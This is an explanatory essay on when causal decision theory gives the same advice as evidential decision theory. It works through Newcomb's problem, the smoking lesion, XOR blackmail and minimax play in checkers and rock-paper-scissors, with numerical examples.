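# When causal decision theory works and when it fails: the part played by other reasoning agents

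## Choices, outcomes and the causal rule

Causal decision theory is a theory of rational choice on which an agent (any person, firm or machine with a choice to make) should take the act whose effects have the highest expected value. On its main rival, evidential decision theory, the agent should take the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. The two theories agree on most everyday choices. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about the cases where the theories differ, and in many of those cases a second agent has predicted the first agent's choice or reasons in exactly the same way as the first.

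Checkers poses no problem for causal decision theory, even though the opponent is a reasoning agent. So the presence of other reasoning agents doesn't separate the cases where the theory works from those where it arguably fails. A few tools are needed to find what does separate them.

### Acts, states and outcomes

An *act* is an option open to the agent. A *state* is a way the world might be, in the respects that affect the result, and an *outcome* is what the agent gets from a given act in a given state. The agent gives each state a *probability*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly she expects it, and each outcome a *utility*, a number that measures how much she wants it. To find an act's *expected utility*, she multiplies the utility of its outcome in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the products.

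*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She wants to pass, and she also wants to have fun. Her utilities, with the probabilities in brackets, are these:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 (0.9) | −8 (0.1) |
| Don't study | 5 (0.2) | −2 (0.8) |

Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. Not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

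One option *dominates* another when it is better in every possible state of the world. An agent with a dominant option can choose it without working out any probabilities, but only if the states are independent of her act. For the student, not studying appears to dominate studying, because it is better if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and better if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). But these states are not independent of her act, since studying raises the probability of passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes this point with a similar example.

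"Independent" can mean two things, however. Requiring that the act provide no evidence about which state holds leads to evidential decision theory, while requiring that the act have no causal influence on which state holds leads to causal decision theory.

### The two formulas

Write K for a state that the act does not affect, P(K) for the probability of that state, and u(a, K) for the utility of doing act a when K holds. Under the causal rule, the agent chooses the act with the highest value of

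U(a) = Σ_K P(K) · u(a, K)

where Σ_K means "add up over all the Ks".

Passing the exam cannot serve as a K, because studying affects it. But a fact about how passing depends on studying can serve as a K, because the student's act has no influence over which such fact is true of her. Suppose the probability is 0.2 that she would pass whatever she did, 0.7 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 that she would fail whatever she did. The expected utility of studying is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, the same figures as before.

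David Lewis, who put the rule in this form in *Causal decision theory* (1981), called each K a *dependency hypothesis*, meaning a full specification of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, he illustrated the idea with a cat called Bruce. Lewis can brush Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. Since any of the three responses could follow each of the three acts, there are 27 dependency hypotheses. On one of them, Bruce doesn't purr whatever Lewis does, so Lewis has no influence over the purring. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) treats each hypothesis as a set of counterfactuals, which state what would happen if the agent took each option.

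Under the evidential rule, the agent chooses the act with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ_K P(K | a) · u(a, K)

where P(K | a), "the probability of K given a", is how probable the agent would think K on learning that she was going to do a. The only difference between the formulas is that P(K | a) has replaced P(K). If learning that she will study gives the student no further clue about which K is true of her, the two probabilities are equal and so are the two answers. If her choice *is* a clue, the evidential rule shifts weight between the Ks as she moves from one option to the next, and the causal rule leaves the weights alone.

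### Setting the act by hand

The second standard form of the causal rule comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm because low air pressure causes both. Air pressure is a *common cause* of the two, which occur together although neither causes the other. A *causal graph* represents each variable as a node and each direct causal influence as an arrow. In this example, arrows run from air pressure to the barometer and to the storm, but no arrow connects the barometer and the storm.

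Now somebody opens the case and pushes the needle up. The needle's position no longer depends on the air pressure, so it is no longer a sign of anything, and the storm is as likely as it was before. This is an *intervention*: setting one variable in the model by hand and cutting its links to its own causes. Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that gives the variable X the value x. In this notation the causal rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

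U(a) = E[u | do(a)]

where E stands for expected value. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, lists some absurdities that follow from using ordinary conditional probabilities here. People would tamper with barometers to make storms less likely, and patients would stay away from the doctor to reduce the probability that they were seriously ill.

The calculation is mechanical enough to write as a program:

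1. Find the node that stands for the agent's act and the node that stands for the payoff.
2. Pick one of the available options.
3. Cut every arrow that leads into the act node, and set the node to that option.
4. Follow the arrows that lead out of the act node and recompute everything downstream of it, as far as the payoff. Leave every other node as it was.
5. Repeat for each remaining option, and take the one with the highest expected payoff.

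The Minding Our Way blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* illustrates the theory with a fortune teller who can reliably read people's destinies from their palms. An agent can pay $10 for palm surgery that guarantees a good reading. People with a good destiny get $100 and people with a bad one get $10. The two destinies are equally likely, and surgery does not change a person's destiny. Setting the act to "surgery" gives the agent $90 or $0, an average of $45. Setting it to "no surgery" gives her $100 or $10, an average of $55, so under the theory she should decline surgery.

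Nothing in that example causes the choice of surgery, so step 3 has nothing to cut. Suppose we add an arrow from destiny to surgery: people with a good destiny tend to want the operation, to the point that 80% of those who have it turn out to have a good destiny, against 20% of those who refuse. Half of all people have it, so the two destinies are still equally common overall. An agent who applies the evidential rule with these figures gets 0.8 × $90 + 0.2 × $0 = $72 for surgery and 0.2 × $100 + 0.8 × $10 = $28 for refusing, and books the operation. An agent who applies the causal rule cuts the new arrow first. Her figures are still $45 and $55, and she refuses. (Defenders of the evidential rule often deny that an agent who could observe her own wish for surgery would still take the act itself as evidence.)

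If the agent has made observations before choosing, she updates her probabilities on them as usual and intervenes only on the act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the rule in this fuller form in *Functional Decision Theory*, and add that they use graphs for convenience. Any version of the causal rule that treats the same things as causally independent of the act will give the same advice. The formula with Ks and the formula with do(a) are therefore usually interchangeable.

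### Choices that involve other players

When the outcome depends on another person's choice, the calculation can treat that choice as part of the state. The same blog post describes a "token trade" between two players. Each holds a token worth $100 to its holder and $200 to the other player, and each must decide, without communicating, whether to give it away. If both give, each gets $200. If both keep, each gets $100. If only one gives, that player gets nothing and the other gets $300. The game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

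Let p be the probability that the other player gives. Keeping is worth 300p + 100(1 − p) dollars and giving is worth 200p dollars. Keeping is worth $100 more whatever p is, so it dominates giving, and an agent who follows the causal rule keeps the token without needing to guess what the other player will do.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the token trade, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to keep, because a player who switched to giving would get nothing instead of $100. Both would be richer if both gave, but that is not an equilibrium because either player could then gain another $100 by keeping.

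In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Checkers is zero-sum if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. The token trade is not zero-sum, because the players get $400 in total if both give but only $200 if both keep.

The test for a Nash equilibrium has the same shape as the causal rule. It changes one player's strategy and holds the others fixed.

### Where the rule came from

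In the 1960s the best-known version of decision theory, Richard Jeffrey's, used conditional probabilities and made no reference to causation. Robert Nozick challenged it in 1969 with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor of the agent's choice has already fixed the prizes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker responded in a 1972 letter to Lewis by suggesting that the probability of a state given the act be replaced with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain". Gibbard and Harper developed and published the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They distinguished an act's "value", which is how welcome the news of it would be, from its "utility", which is how well it serves the agent's goals, and argued that utility should guide choice.

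Stalnaker's formula requires a fact about what would happen under each option, and sometimes there may not be one. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines someone charging $100 for a $1 bet on a coin toss. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. Each therefore gets probability zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero and buying it looks no worse than declining. Lewis's 1981 version avoids this problem because a dependency hypothesis can specify the *chances* that each act would produce. Brian Skyrms had arrived at nearly the same formula in 1980. Gallow shows that the founders' formulas coincide under fairly mild assumptions, so speaking of one causal rule does little harm.

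A simple case shows what Lewis wanted to correct. An agent can take a small good, worth g to her. She may also suffer a great evil, worth −e to her, and she is sure that nothing she does now affects whether she will. Some earlier condition makes people more likely both to take the good and to suffer the evil, so taking the good is bad news. Under the evidential formula, she should refuse the good whenever taking it raises the probability of the evil by more than g/e. If the evil is a hundred times as large as the good, any rise above one percentage point is enough. Yet refusing does nothing to prevent the evil and only spares her the bad news, which Lewis compared to playing the ostrich. Under the causal formula, she should take the good, since it adds g in every state.

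In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis (1988) accepted that the older, noncausal theory works well enough when the causal relations suit it, as they very often do. He also acknowledged that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed about which choice in a Newcomb problem is rational.

The causal rule may also work only under certain conditions. One form of the rule holds the probabilities of the Ks fixed as the act varies, and the other holds fixed every node that is not downstream of the act. Both treat the agent's choice as if it had no causes, although it does have them. This looks harmless in the barometer and exam cases, but it raises the question of what an agent assumes about the rest of the world when she changes only her act and holds everything else fixed.

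## When it is safe to vary the choice and hold everything else fixed

The causal and evidential rules agree when the agent's choice gives no evidence about which K is true. She can check case by case whether it does. When it does, philosophers disagree about whether she may ignore that evidence.

### The condition and its derivation

Subtracting the formula for U(a) from the one for V(a) gives

V(a) − U(a) = Σ_K [P(K | a) − P(K)] · u(a, K)

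The adequacy condition is that P(K | a) = P(K) for every K. When it holds, each bracket is zero and the two values are equal. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, V(a) is the average payoff of people who do a in her situation. So if the condition also holds for an act, the causal calculation gives the payoff she can expect from it.

The condition only needs to hold for Ks that affect the payoff. Someone's choice of a red umbrella may be a clue to their taste in music, but that taste has no effect on how wet they get.

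The condition also allows an act to be correlated with its own effects. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write K for the factors that an act does not influence and C for the factors that it does. The two rules then become

V(a) = Σ_K P(K | a) · Σ_C P(C | K, a) · u(a, K, C)

U(a) = Σ_K P(K) · Σ_C P(C | K, a) · u(a, K, C)

The inner sums are identical, so under both rules the student's probability of passing rises when she studies. In effect, the condition is that the act causes every factor that affects the payoff and is correlated with the act.

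When the condition fails, the causal graph usually contains a common cause that affects the act and, by a separate route, the payoff. Intervening on the act removes the resulting correlation. If the graph has no such common cause, there is no such correlation to remove, and E[u | a] = E[u | do(a)]. A common cause is also harmless if the agent has already observed it, since she can't learn anything more about it from her act.

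An agent who only wants to know which option is best can tolerate some correlation between the choice and K. If a beats b in the causal calculation, the evidential calculation ranks them the same way unless the correlations favor b by more than a's lead. In Lewis's case of the small good and the great evil, the order reverses when the correlation passes the threshold g/e. A moderate correlation can therefore be harmless when the stakes are similar, but a tiny one can reverse the order when something enormous depends on K.

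### A 30% chance of rain

An agent is about to leave home and the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Her utilities are these:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella is worth 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7, and leaving it is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she takes it.

Suppose her diary shows that she takes her umbrella on one day in three, and that it rains on 60% of those days and 15% of the others, or 30% of days overall. If she put these frequencies into the evidential formula, taking the umbrella would be worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4 and leaving it would be worth 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. She would leave the umbrella at home because days without it tend to be dry.

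She has used the wrong frequencies. They mix days with good and bad forecasts, and she carries the umbrella mostly when the forecast is bad. Today she knows the forecast is 30%. Among days with that forecast, it rains equally often whether or not she takes the umbrella, so both rules give 7.7 and 7. The forecast *screens off* the rain from her choice, meaning that once she knows the forecast, her choice carries no further information about the rain.

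The condition could still fail only if the rain were connected to the way she deliberates, but nothing that makes a person cautious also makes it rain. The weather does influence her choice, but only through what she sees, hears and feels, all of which she can take into account before she chooses.

We can usually hold the state of machinery fixed too. Brake pads wear down at the same rate whatever their owner is inclined to decide. A possible exception is a careless driver who both skips services and overtakes on blind bends, so that an urge to overtake is weak evidence that the brakes are bad. But the driver can check when the car was last serviced, and the urge then adds little or no further evidence about the brakes.

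Whether the condition holds does not depend on the payoffs. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem that has no predictor. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Under both rules, she should take both, which gets her $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Adding a reliable predictor changes only P(K | a), not the payoffs, and that is enough to make the rules lead to different choices.

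### Palms and lesions

Nature contains correlations that can mislead a decision-maker. In the palm-surgery example from Minding Our Way, surgery has an expected payoff of $45 and refusal $55. The post describes a bad reasoner who books the operation because nine out of ten people whose palms show a good fortune do well in life. On that figure, surgery would seem to be worth 0.9 × $90 = $81. But the figure describes people with natural palms, and surgery breaks the link between palm and destiny, just as pushing a barometer's needle breaks the link between barometer and storm. In the simple version, half of those who have surgery have a good destiny, the same as everyone else, so the adequacy condition holds and an agent who follows the evidential rule also declines.

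The condition fails only if destiny also affects who wants the operation, as in the variant where the evidential rule favored surgery. The most discussed case of this kind is the *smoking lesion*, which Skyrms put forward in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, so smokers get cancer far more often than other people. Should an agent who would enjoy smoking, and who can't tell whether she has the lesion, smoke? (The standard lesion affects only her desires. One that affected her decision procedure would be a different problem.)

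The story has a real ancestor. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, in the hope that people who believed it would keep smoking. The chapter's toy model uses these utilities:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Don't smoke | −10 | 0 |

The agent thinks cancer has a probability of 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. Under the evidential rule, smoking is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so she should abstain, although she is sure smoking does her no harm. Under the causal rule, the probability of cancer is the same for both options. If half of all people smoke, that probability is 0.5, so smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −5. Smoking is worth 1 more than abstaining at any other probability too.

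Most writers on the case think the causal rule is right here, since abstaining only avoids learning bad news and doesn't change it, but the adequacy condition fails. An agent who smokes after calculating a payoff of −4 belongs to a group that averages −7, and one who abstains after calculating −5 belongs to a group that averages −2. The causal calculation forecasts both payoffs poorly, but on the majority view it still ranks the options correctly. So the condition is sufficient for trusting the causal rule but may not be necessary.

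### The tickle defence

Defenders of the evidential rule reply that a realistic agent wouldn't treat smoking as evidence of the lesion. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Suppose the agent notices a strong craving. The craving is already evidence that she has the lesion, and giving in to it adds no more. The forecast played the same role in the umbrella case. If she now puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 whether or not she smokes, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining is worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8. Under the evidential rule, she should now smoke, by the same margin of 1 as under the causal rule. This reply is called the *tickle defence*, after the noticeable "tickle" that the lesion supposedly produces.

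Ellery Eells extended the defence in the early 1980s to cases without any special feeling. Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person choose an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that favor it. If she knows what her beliefs and desires are (Eells called this knowledge a "metatickle"), her act tells her nothing more about the common cause. With T for that knowledge,

P(K | a, T) = P(K | T)

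for every act and every K. The adequacy condition would then hold for anyone who had reflected enough, and the evidential rule would give the causal rule's answers without mentioning causes.

Lewis accepted that this works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other influences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich objected that an agent might know her beliefs and desires but not how they produce her choice. Huttegger replies to Lewis that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories. He adds that the causal rule can also demand too much of a limited agent, who must weigh all the relevant causal relationships.

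Even an agent with full access to her own attitudes faces a further difficulty, because the correlation may not vanish as she moves from indecision to a choice. Skyrms modelled this process for Newcomb's problem, in which the closed box holds the million only if the predictor expected her to take that box alone. In the model, she leans further towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential value, and the correlation between her act and the money fades as she becomes nearly certain what she will do.

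At first she is undecided and the correlation is strong, so she moves towards taking one box. As she does, the correlation weakens, until taking one box raises the probability of the million by only 0.001. That increase is worth 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000, the same as the open box, so the options tie. She stays there, almost settled on one box, so the evidential rule has not led her to the causal answer of taking both.

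Huttegger sees no good reason for the agent to stop thinking at a tie while her act and the contents of the box are still correlated. In Huttegger's own model, the agent keeps examining her attitudes, the correlation keeps shrinking, and she ends up taking both boxes. This seems closer to what Eells had in mind, but it assumes that reflection removes the correlation. Huttegger grants that it sometimes won't, for instance when the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. The defence is safe for an agent who acts with what Huttegger calls *integrity*, meaning that her choice depends only on her probabilities, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses.

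Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion is so confused that philosophers should abandon it. The agent has to be uncertain about her own desires, which is strange. And if everyone in her population followed the evidential rule, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and cancer. The case works only if she differs from the people who supplied the statistics and doesn't know it.

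### Correlations that self-knowledge does not remove

Yudkowsky and Soares replace the lesion with other cases, including one in which an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny probability that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do, and she would then need a $1,000 check-up. If she is sure that she would otherwise take the $1, taking the $100 would prove that a ray had struck her. The evidential value of taking the $100 is therefore $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so she takes the $1. Inspecting her desires doesn't help, because the ray bypasses them. Under the causal rule, the probability of a ray is the same for both options, so taking the $100 is better by $99.

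However, an agent with any ordinary doubt about what she will do avoids the trap. If the probability of a ray is one in a million, she falls into it only if she thinks the probability that she will decide on the $100 is less than about nine in a million.

Their second case, *XOR blackmail*, doesn't depend on such extreme confidence. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000 and explaining that he sends it only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house has no termites, and refusing is conclusive evidence that it does. The evidential value of paying is −$1,000 and that of refusing is −$1,000,000, so she pays. She does so even if she knows her own mind perfectly, provided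 that she gives each option some probability.

Paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, though. If p is the probability of an infestation, the causal values are −$1,000 − p × $1,000,000 for paying and −p × $1,000,000 for refusing, so she refuses. This correlation has a different source from the one in the smoking lesion. The termites and her predicted response both affect whether the letter arrives, and two unrelated factors can become correlated for someone who has observed their common effect. To apply the graph test, the agent therefore has to look for correlations created by what she has observed, as well as for unobserved common causes.

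Isaacs and Levinstein constructed a case without an exotic predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. They show him a light in each of two rounds and erase his memory in between. Each light has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. He now sees a red light, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw one.

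If John doesn't pay, he should think torture 90% likely. If he does pay, the light in front of him might be a rigged one, which makes it weaker evidence and lowers the probability to about 87%. (Isaacs and Levinstein calculate the 87% figure for a version in which the light is bright in one round and dim in the other, to avoid a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are exactly alike.) So he should pay his dollar under the evidential rule, even though the coin landed before he saw any light, but keep it under the causal rule. The tickle defence can't help, because the relevant evidence is John's actual choice, and no prior urge can stand in for it.

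### Does the number of agents matter?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe when the rival theories agree in nearly the same terms as the adequacy condition. The theories give the same advice when events correlate with the agent's act only because the act causes them, so that E[u | a] = E[u | do(a)]. Because Yudkowsky and Soares include their own functional decision theory among the rivals, and on that theory an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure, they also allow the act to depend on that output. Their example of a case that violates the condition is one where another actor predicts the agent's behavior.

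In *Decision Theories*, a primer posted on the forum Less Wrong that leads into a series on decision rules as programs, Patrick LaVictoire writes that choosing "would be simple" if there were no other agents. An agent would model the world, estimate how likely each consequence is under each act, and take the act with the highest expected utility. When other agents are present, an agent who follows the causal rule assumes that their simultaneous decisions would stay the same whatever she decided, and LaVictoire attributes the rule's failures to that assumption.

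A commenter objected that the difference between causal and evidential decision theory has nothing to do with other agents, since both theories treat other people as features of the environment. The theories differ over what "how likely each consequence is under each act" means, and this can matter even when nobody else is present, as in the smoking lesion problem. Someone replying agreed that the theories disagree there, but thought the evidential rule was clearly at fault and could not think of a one-player game in which the causal rule goes wrong.

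The objection is correct that the condition doesn't mention agents. The reply is about which theory gives better advice once the condition has failed. In the smoking lesion and cosmic-ray cases, the causal rule ignores real information about the agent's prospects, but that information concerns a lesion or a ray that would be there whatever she had reason to choose.

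## Why an opponent at checkers causes no trouble

Causal decision theory works for a checkers player even though her opponent tries to guess her plans and wants her to lose. It works because he waits until she has moved and then responds to what he sees on the board. Another mind's influence on the result is therefore not enough to make the theory fail.

### A game of two moves

Suppose a checkers game has one move left for the agent and then one reply for her opponent. The player with fewer pieces then pays the other $1 for each piece of difference. She can advance, trade or retreat, and he can then jump left or right. Her winnings in dollars are below, and his are the negatives of hers.

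| | He replies left | He replies right |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 3 | −2 |
| Trade | 0 | 1 |
| Retreat | −1 | 4 |

She works backwards from his best reply to each move. If she advances, his best reply is right, which costs her $2. If she trades, his best reply is left, and nobody pays anything. If she retreats, his best reply is again left, which costs her $1. She should therefore trade.

This calculation is the ordinary causal rule. Her move doesn't affect his skill or what he wants, which determine how he would answer each of the three moves. A *way of replying* is a full list of his answers, one for each of her moves. With two possible answers to each of three moves, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways of replying. These are the Ks in the formula, like the 27 patterns of purring in Lewis's example of the cat. She keeps her probabilities for the eight ways fixed while she compares her moves.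 His actual reply can still depend on her move, and it changes from left to right if she advances instead of trading.

She would lose money if she held his reply itself fixed. If she expected to trade, she would expect him to reply left. The table lists $3 for advancing against "left", so she would advance, and she would lose $2 when he replied right.

In a causal graph of the game, arrows run from her move to the position, from the position to his reply, and from his reply to the payoff. An intervention on her move cuts only the arrows that lead into it, so these arrows remain. LaVictoire made the same point about chess in a comment under *Decision Theories*, saying that the causal rule accounts for the link between a player's current move and the opponent's next one.

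*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which extends causal graphs to several decision-makers, makes a related distinction between changes that come after the players have settled their policies and changes they learn of beforehand. A *policy* is a player's rule for what to do in each situation that might come up. If the change comes after, the policies stay the same and only their results change. If the players learn of it beforehand, they may pick different policies, and in effect they are playing a slightly different game. A checkers player doesn't change her opponent's policy by comparing her moves, but if she announced her whole strategy before the game, he could adapt his policy to it.

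The same method works for longer games. Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, define the amount M(v) that a player can guarantee herself from a position v:

- If the game is over at v, M(v) is her payoff.
- If it is her turn, M(v) is the largest M among the positions she can move to.
- If it is his turn, M(v) is the smallest M among the positions he can move to.

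Programmers call this calculation *minimax search*. It already accounts for what each player thinks about the other. To work out his reply, she has to consider what he expects her to do next, but each step of this reasoning concerns a later and shorter game, so the reasoning ends when the game does. Simultaneous moves have no such stopping point. Minding Our Way notes that reasoning about an opponent who is reasoning about you then risks an infinite regress, and that game theorists avoid it by looking for Nash equilibria.

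No program can search every line of a long game, so programs look some number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Bad estimates produce bad moves, but this problem doesn't require an opponent. A bad weather forecast can also lead someone to make the wrong decision about taking an umbrella.

### When the opponent has forecast the move

But the agent's present move comes partway through the game. A good opponent chose his previous move by predicting how she would answer it, so she faces this position partly because of that prediction. The predictor in Newcomb's problem also acts first and on a forecast, so we need to explain why checkers isn't a series of Newcomb problems.

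In Newcomb's problem, the forecast determines what is in a closed box, and her choice is a clue to the contents. One difference in checkers is that she can see what the forecast influenced, which is where the pieces stand. Their position screens off the forecast, as the weather report screened off the rain in the umbrella case.

But seeing the board isn't enough, because the opponent's forecast may already have worsened the player's position. Suppose opponents could steer sound players into bad positions while leaving reckless players in good ones. Sound players would then do worse overall, even though each made the best of her position.

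To see whether this can happen, we can add one earlier move to the example. The opponent could have offered a piece, which leads to the decision in the table above, or held back, which leads to a quiet position worth $1 to the agent if both play well. He foresaw that she would answer the offer by trading, which would cost him nothing. Since holding back would cost him $1, he made the offer.

She would have preferred him to hold back, but no other habit of hers would have persuaded him to. If he had expected her to retreat, he would have expected to win $1 after the offer, and if he had expected her to advance, $2, so either habit would have made the offer more attractive to him. To deter him, she would need an answer to the offer that earned her more than $1 against good replies, and her best answer earns nothing. If she had an answer that good, she would play it even if it had no effect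 on his decision to make the offer.

Chen and colleagues prove the general result for finite zero-sum games in which both players see every move. If the agent announces a strategy and commits to it, and her opponent then plays his best reply, the most she can get is M at the start of the game. She can secure the same amount without announcing anything. The result holds even if her strategy includes random choices.

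The proof works back from the end of the game. At a final position there is nothing left to announce, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for every position one move further on. If it is her turn, her strategy picks one of those positions or a random mixture of them, and neither can be worth more than the best position. If it is his turn, he can move to the position with the smallest M, and by assumption she can't get more than that M from there. So the claim also holds for the current position, and repeating the argument extends it back to the first.

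She can also be sure of getting at least M. The definition assumes that he always makes the reply that hurts her most, so a strategy that secures M does so against every opponent, including one who can read her mind or who runs the same program as she does. No correlation between his play and hers can push her below M.

Threats and promises are useless in these games for a similar reason. A threat frightens him only if carrying it out would leave him worse off than he could otherwise expect, but then it would leave her better off, so she wouldn't need to threaten. A promise attracts him only if it gives him more than he could get without it, which means less for her.

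### Opponents who make mistakes

The upper limit on what she can gain holds only if her opponent makes no mistakes. Most opponents do make mistakes, and an agent following the causal rule can take them into account. Suppose the opponent in the first table picks the wrong reply with probability e, whichever move she makes. Advancing is then worth −2 + 5e, trading is worth e, and retreating is worth −1 + 5e. If he errs one time in ten, these come to −1.5, 0.1 and −0.5, so she should still trade. If he errs four times in ten, they come to 0, 0.4 and 1, so she should retreat. Retreating becomes better than trading once he errs more than one time in four.

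A player who always assumed perfect replies would miss chances to exploit a weak opponent. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, criticize equilibrium play in zero-sum games for the same reason, calling it overly conservative against weak opponents. An agent who follows the causal rule can exploit such opponents if her beliefs about them are accurate.

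But the agent can't get every gain by choosing well one move at a time. Suppose the earlier opponent, who must either offer a piece or hold back, can see only two moves ahead. The position after she advances then looks as if it will cost him $3, and he finds the strong reply on the right only once that position is on the board. He makes the offer if he expects her to trade, which leaves her with nothing, but he holds back if he is convinced that she always advances, and she wins $1.

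So a reputation for reckless advances would be worth $1 to her. She won't get that reputation by following the causal rule, because if he makes the offer, she has every reason to trade. This requires him to be good at predicting her moves but bad at judging positions, which is odd but possible. In this case, commitment would help her even in a zero-sum game with open information.

Kroer and Sandholm study this kind of exploitation in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019). A rational player commits to a strategy against an opponent who looks only a fixed number of moves ahead and judges the positions there by a rule of thumb. To calculate the best strategy, the rational player has to know that rule, and Kroer and Sandholm warn that a player who gets it wrong may be exploited instead. In the example, if the opponent looks further ahead than she thinks, he will make the offer,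 she will advance as she committed to do, and she will lose $2, when she would have lost nothing by playing soundly.

### Rock-paper-scissors against a mind-reader

Rock-paper-scissors is also zero-sum, and the opponent is still sound, but both players move at the same time. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Every throw loses to some other throw, so the agent can't protect herself with a fixed choice, but she can with a random one. If she plays each throw with probability one third, she wins, loses and ties equally often whatever her opponent does, and her expected payoff is 0. If she instead plays rock with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.3 each, he can throw paper every time and gain an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round.

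John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. The highest expected payoff one player can guarantee with a random mixture equals the lowest to which the other can hold her. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the best mixture for a player to commit to in such a game is therefore also her equilibrium mixture. A player who adopts it could publish her probabilities without losing anything.

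But if he can foresee the throw itself, he answers rock with paper and paper with scissors, and she loses every round. Conitzer stresses that announcing a mixture leaves the opponent guessing, whereas picking an option at random and showing him the pick does not. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they don't. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) shows that this game is worth 0 to a player who mixes evenly and −1 to one who must commit to a visible side. The outcome depends on which changes each player can see, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) builds this into the graphs by letting each agent respond only to the interventions it can see.

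She therefore needs randomness that he can't predict. A memorized list of throws won't work if he can read her mind, and neither will a computer's pseudo-random sequence if he can run the same program. Commenters on *Decision Theories* discussed a predictor who bets someone $100 that she can predict what they will eat for breakfast. One proposed choosing from a long list of options using random numbers generated from radioactive decay. Another replied that the predictor was supplying the numbers herself.

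Even if the agent has a die whose roll nobody can predict, the causal rule gives her no positive reason to use it. Under the rule, rolling is worth the average of the three throws, so it can at best tie with the throw she values most.

Changing the stakes makes this expensive. Say that a win pays her $2, a loss costs her $1, a tie pays nothing, and she may walk away with nothing instead of throwing. Her opponent has already fixed his throw on the basis of a perfect forecast. Let r, p and s be her probabilities that he has chosen rock, paper and scissors. Under the causal rule, her options are worth:

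- Rock: 2s − p
- Paper: 2r − s
- Scissors: 2p − r

These add up to r + p + s = 1, so at least one of them is worth a third of a dollar or more, whatever she believes about his throw. She should therefore play, and she loses $1. If the offer is repeated, she should accept it again. Losing a hundred times might convince her that he always beats her throw, but the three values would still add up to 1. If she chose her throws with a die he couldn't predict, she would earn an average of 33 cents a round. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar trap, in which an agent that follows the causal rule keeps choosing to play a game it can't win against a predictor who has its source code.

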